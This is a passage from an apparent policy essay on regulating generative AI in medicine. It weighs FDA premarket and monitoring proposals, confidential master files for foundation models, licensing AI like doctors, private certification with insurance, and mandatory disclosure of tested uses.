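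Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice. One current pilot, TEMPO, goes further than the paper. MedTech Dive reports that it lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

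### Confidential files on foundation models

A company that builds a medical product on someone else's foundation model may know little about how the developer trained it or where it fails. The FDA's possible solution is a master file, which the developer would send to the agency in confidence. With the developer's permission, product makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA what is in the capsule without telling every drug company that uses it.

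A file could cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results for different patient groups, and the developer's promises to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the product's maker would still have to show that the whole product was safe and effective.

Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Customers could supply some of that incentive, because a hospital software company would have a reason to choose the developer whose model made it easier to get through review. A developer with embarrassing results would still have good reason not to file.

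Even a complete file would help only the FDA. A hospital that wanted to know how often the model misreads drug doses couldn't consult the file, but the weak version of the labeling proposal could make that figure public. The two approaches could work together, with developers disclosing architecture and training data in the confidential file and known failures publicly.

### Who should be responsible

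The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

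The providers have a strong case on testing before sale, since a maker can run one large study instead of hundreds of hospitals repeating it. Their case on monitoring is weaker, because the hospital knows which patients came back sicker. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but don't always do so, and that hospitals should vet AI tools and use them responsibly. A sensible division would have hospitals report patient outcomes and require makers to investigate and fix problems.

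The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. At its June 2026 meeting, it adopted policies that demand transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage decisions, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). These policies conflict with Price's hope that AI could eventually work without constant supervision. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping physicians in charge of oversight, but nobody has yet shown that an unsupervised chatbot is safe enough for most clinical work.

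Lawyers disagree less about the FDA's authority than the agency's disclaimer might suggest. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the need for legislation an unanswered question. Lenz is more definite, saying that the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes but those for monitoring may need new powers. If so, the FDA couldn't safely relax its premarket requirements until Congress acted. Covington thinks any formal policy could be months or years away.

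### Licences and private certificates

Some doctors and researchers would license clinical AI the way states license doctors. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, summarises a medical journal article arguing that general-purpose language models in clinical use probably meet the definition of a device but remain largely unregulated, and that licensing would be more agile. Bressman, quoted by Awesome Capital (2026), describes a version in which AI would be rigorously trained before release and supervised in use. Bressman presents it as an alternative to the FDA's pathways, not as a step-by-step plan.

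The main attraction of licensing AI the way doctors are licensed is that the licence wouldn't be limited to a list of approved tasks. A licence for "primary care under supervision" could cover thousands of questions that no one would certify individually. The supervised period would also reveal mistakes that an exam missed.

But licensing works for doctors partly because a doctor has a career to lose. A model doesn't, so any penalty has to fall on a company. A flaw in a model can also affect every hospital that uses it on the same day, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. A major update may change a model so much that its old exam results no longer apply. The AMA isn't ready to endorse licensing AI, though a resolution reported by Awesome Capital asks it to study the idea for autonomous clinical AI.

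Private certification doesn't need a new law. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with outside audits and insurance. Auditors examine a company's safeguards and test its agent for problems such as data leaks and made-up answers. At launch, a certificate lasted a year and required technical tests at least every quarter, which keeps up with model updates better than a single examination. But AIUC-1 mainly covers an agent's general safeguards, so a hospital couldn't learn from a certificate how often the agent misses emergencies.

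Insurance gives someone other than the seller a financial reason to find faults. An insurer that expects to pay for a chatbot's mistakes will want to know how many it makes. However, insurers only pay when someone makes a claim, and people who never learn that a chatbot's advice harmed them won't make one.

Private certifiers also get their income from the companies they judge. In Europe, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while paying the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system. TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud, which French inspectors eventually discovered. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or inspect devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. An AI certifier should therefore test the product directly, without warning and with undisclosed test cases, instead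 of mainly reviewing the developer's paperwork.

| | FDA discussion paper | Licensing like doctors | Private certificate with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The maker, perhaps with independent testers; the FDA reviews the results | Examiners, then supervising clinicians | An outside auditor |
| Who pays | The maker | Probably the maker, through fees | The company that wants the certificate |
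| What lapses when the model changes | Possibly nothing if retesting goes well; some changes could need FDA authorisation | Undecided, but a major update should require a new exam | The certificate, if the product fails a retest or the company doesn't renew |
| Who answers for errors | The maker answers to the FDA, and courts decide compensation | A board could suspend the licence; who pays patients is undecided | The company, with an insurer paying up to the policy's limit |

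None of these systems guarantees that a certified product improves patients' health. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) warns doctors to treat FDA clearance as a minimum, because many of them reasonably assume it means rigorous evaluation. Certifiers could reduce this false confidence by printing the certified use, version and measured error rate on the certificate instead of a simple pass.

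### How developers might respond

Developers might ban every risky use to protect themselves. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, has had a similar effect. It requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals, and many post warnings without testing because an unnecessary warning costs them little. A blanket ban with no explanation would trigger no duty under the weak version. Under the strong version, a ban on medical use could keep a general chatbot out of the certification system while people continued to ask it about their symptoms.

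Companies already avoid medical-device rules in this way. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," for instance by focusing on administrative work, and that nobody wants to be "the guinea pig." A developer's restrictions can also prevent its customers from building certified products on its models. Google, for example, once barred customers from using its models for anything that needed device clearance.

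The best reply is that developers lose revenue when they ban a use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched health products since Google wrote that rule, presumably because they see a large market. Regulators can also disregard a ban that contradicts a product's marketing or design, as the FDA does with disclaimers.

**Dropping restrictions or the reasons for them.** The most serious objection to the weak version is still that it rewards developers for leaving their restrictions unexplained.

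Lawmakers could avoid this by attaching the duty to a list of important uses instead of to the restriction. For each listed use, such as triage or ranking job applicants, a developer would have to state whether it had tested its model for that use and publish any results. The duty would be the same whether the developer banned the use, promoted it or ignored it, so a developer would gain nothing by deleting an explanation. This goes further than the original weak version, and someone would have to keep the list short, but developers wouldn't need anyone's permission or any new tests, because they could still say "we have not tested this."

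Missing explanations are less of a problem for the strong version because sellers need authorisation regardless of their usage policies. They would argue instead about whether they were offering the product for a regulated use.

**Publishing evidence.** Some developers would publish good results voluntarily. In economic theory, this can lead others to publish too. Buyers become suspicious of sellers that publish nothing, so sellers with average results start publishing, and eventually only the worst don't. This works only if buyers notice when a seller hasn't published and understand the results of those that have.

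The economist Alan Mathios tested this by comparing salad dressing sales before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. Once every dressing had to have one, the fattiest lost sales, which suggests that shoppers hadn't fully understood what a missing label meant. Hospitals buying a triage assistant would probably be more suspicious than people choosing a dressing, but someone asking a chatbot about a rash might not be. There is therefore a reasonable case for making disclosure compulsory, even if some developers would disclose voluntarily.

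The FDA's focus on the finished product encourages leaving certification to deployers, which often makes sense because the hospital or its software supplier knows better than OpenAI what the product is for. But a deployer can't explain a failure that comes from training data it has never seen, and dozens of companies might pay to discover the same flaw in the same model. Under the weak version, a developer that had found the flaw would publish it once for all of them. The strong version should make deployers responsible for certification but require developers to disclose known failures, even for uses they ban.

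### Open models, small companies and unprofitable uses

Anyone can alter a copy of an open-weight model, so the model in general can't be certified, but a deployer can certify a product built on one fixed copy. The deployer even has an advantage over customers of a hosted model, because the developer can't change that copy without the deployer's knowledge. The weak version would require only test results for the model as the developer released it, with a warning that they may not apply to altered copies.

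Read literally, the strong version could make it illegal to release weights, because a developer can't get authorisation for every use that strangers might find. That would do far more damage than the evidence justifies. Lawmakers could instead apply the rule only to people who offer a product for a regulated use, and exempt researchers who publish weights and people who run them at home. The rule would not cover some dangerous private uses, but certification could hardly prevent those anyway.

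Small companies would find certification expensive. In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $26,000 to review a 510(k) submission and about $174,000 for a De Novo request, although small businesses could pay a quarter of those fees. The studies can cost much more. Large developers might welcome the strong version because it would keep out competitors. Shared test sets and lower fees would help small companies, and the monitoring trade-off could help where a professional checks the output. The weak version is much cheaper because a small developer that has done no tests can disclose that.

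The hardest uses to protect are those that help people but don't earn any company enough to pay for certification. A chatbot that explains hospital letters in a language with few speakers could be one. The first company to certify it would pay for the studies, and competitors might then use its work to get their own products approved more cheaply. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argues that the FDA's method of approving products for very specific purposes won't work for generative AI. The American Hospital Association complained to the FDA that the 510(k) process limits how many indications a company can seek at once, 24x7 reported.

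Device law has a partial remedy for rare diseases. If a condition affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, a maker can ask for a humanitarian exemption. It must show that the device is reasonably safe and that its probable benefit outweighs the risks, but it doesn't have to prove that the device works. Lawmakers could offer a similar exemption for neglected uses of AI, or use public funds to pay for the tests.

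That would still leave thousands of minor uses without a sponsor, but the weak version would keep them all legal. The strong version could do so only if it limited required certification to a short list of uses where the software acts with little supervision and a mistake could be severe, such as starting treatment for a stroke. A chatbot should be able to explain an appointment letter without a certificate.
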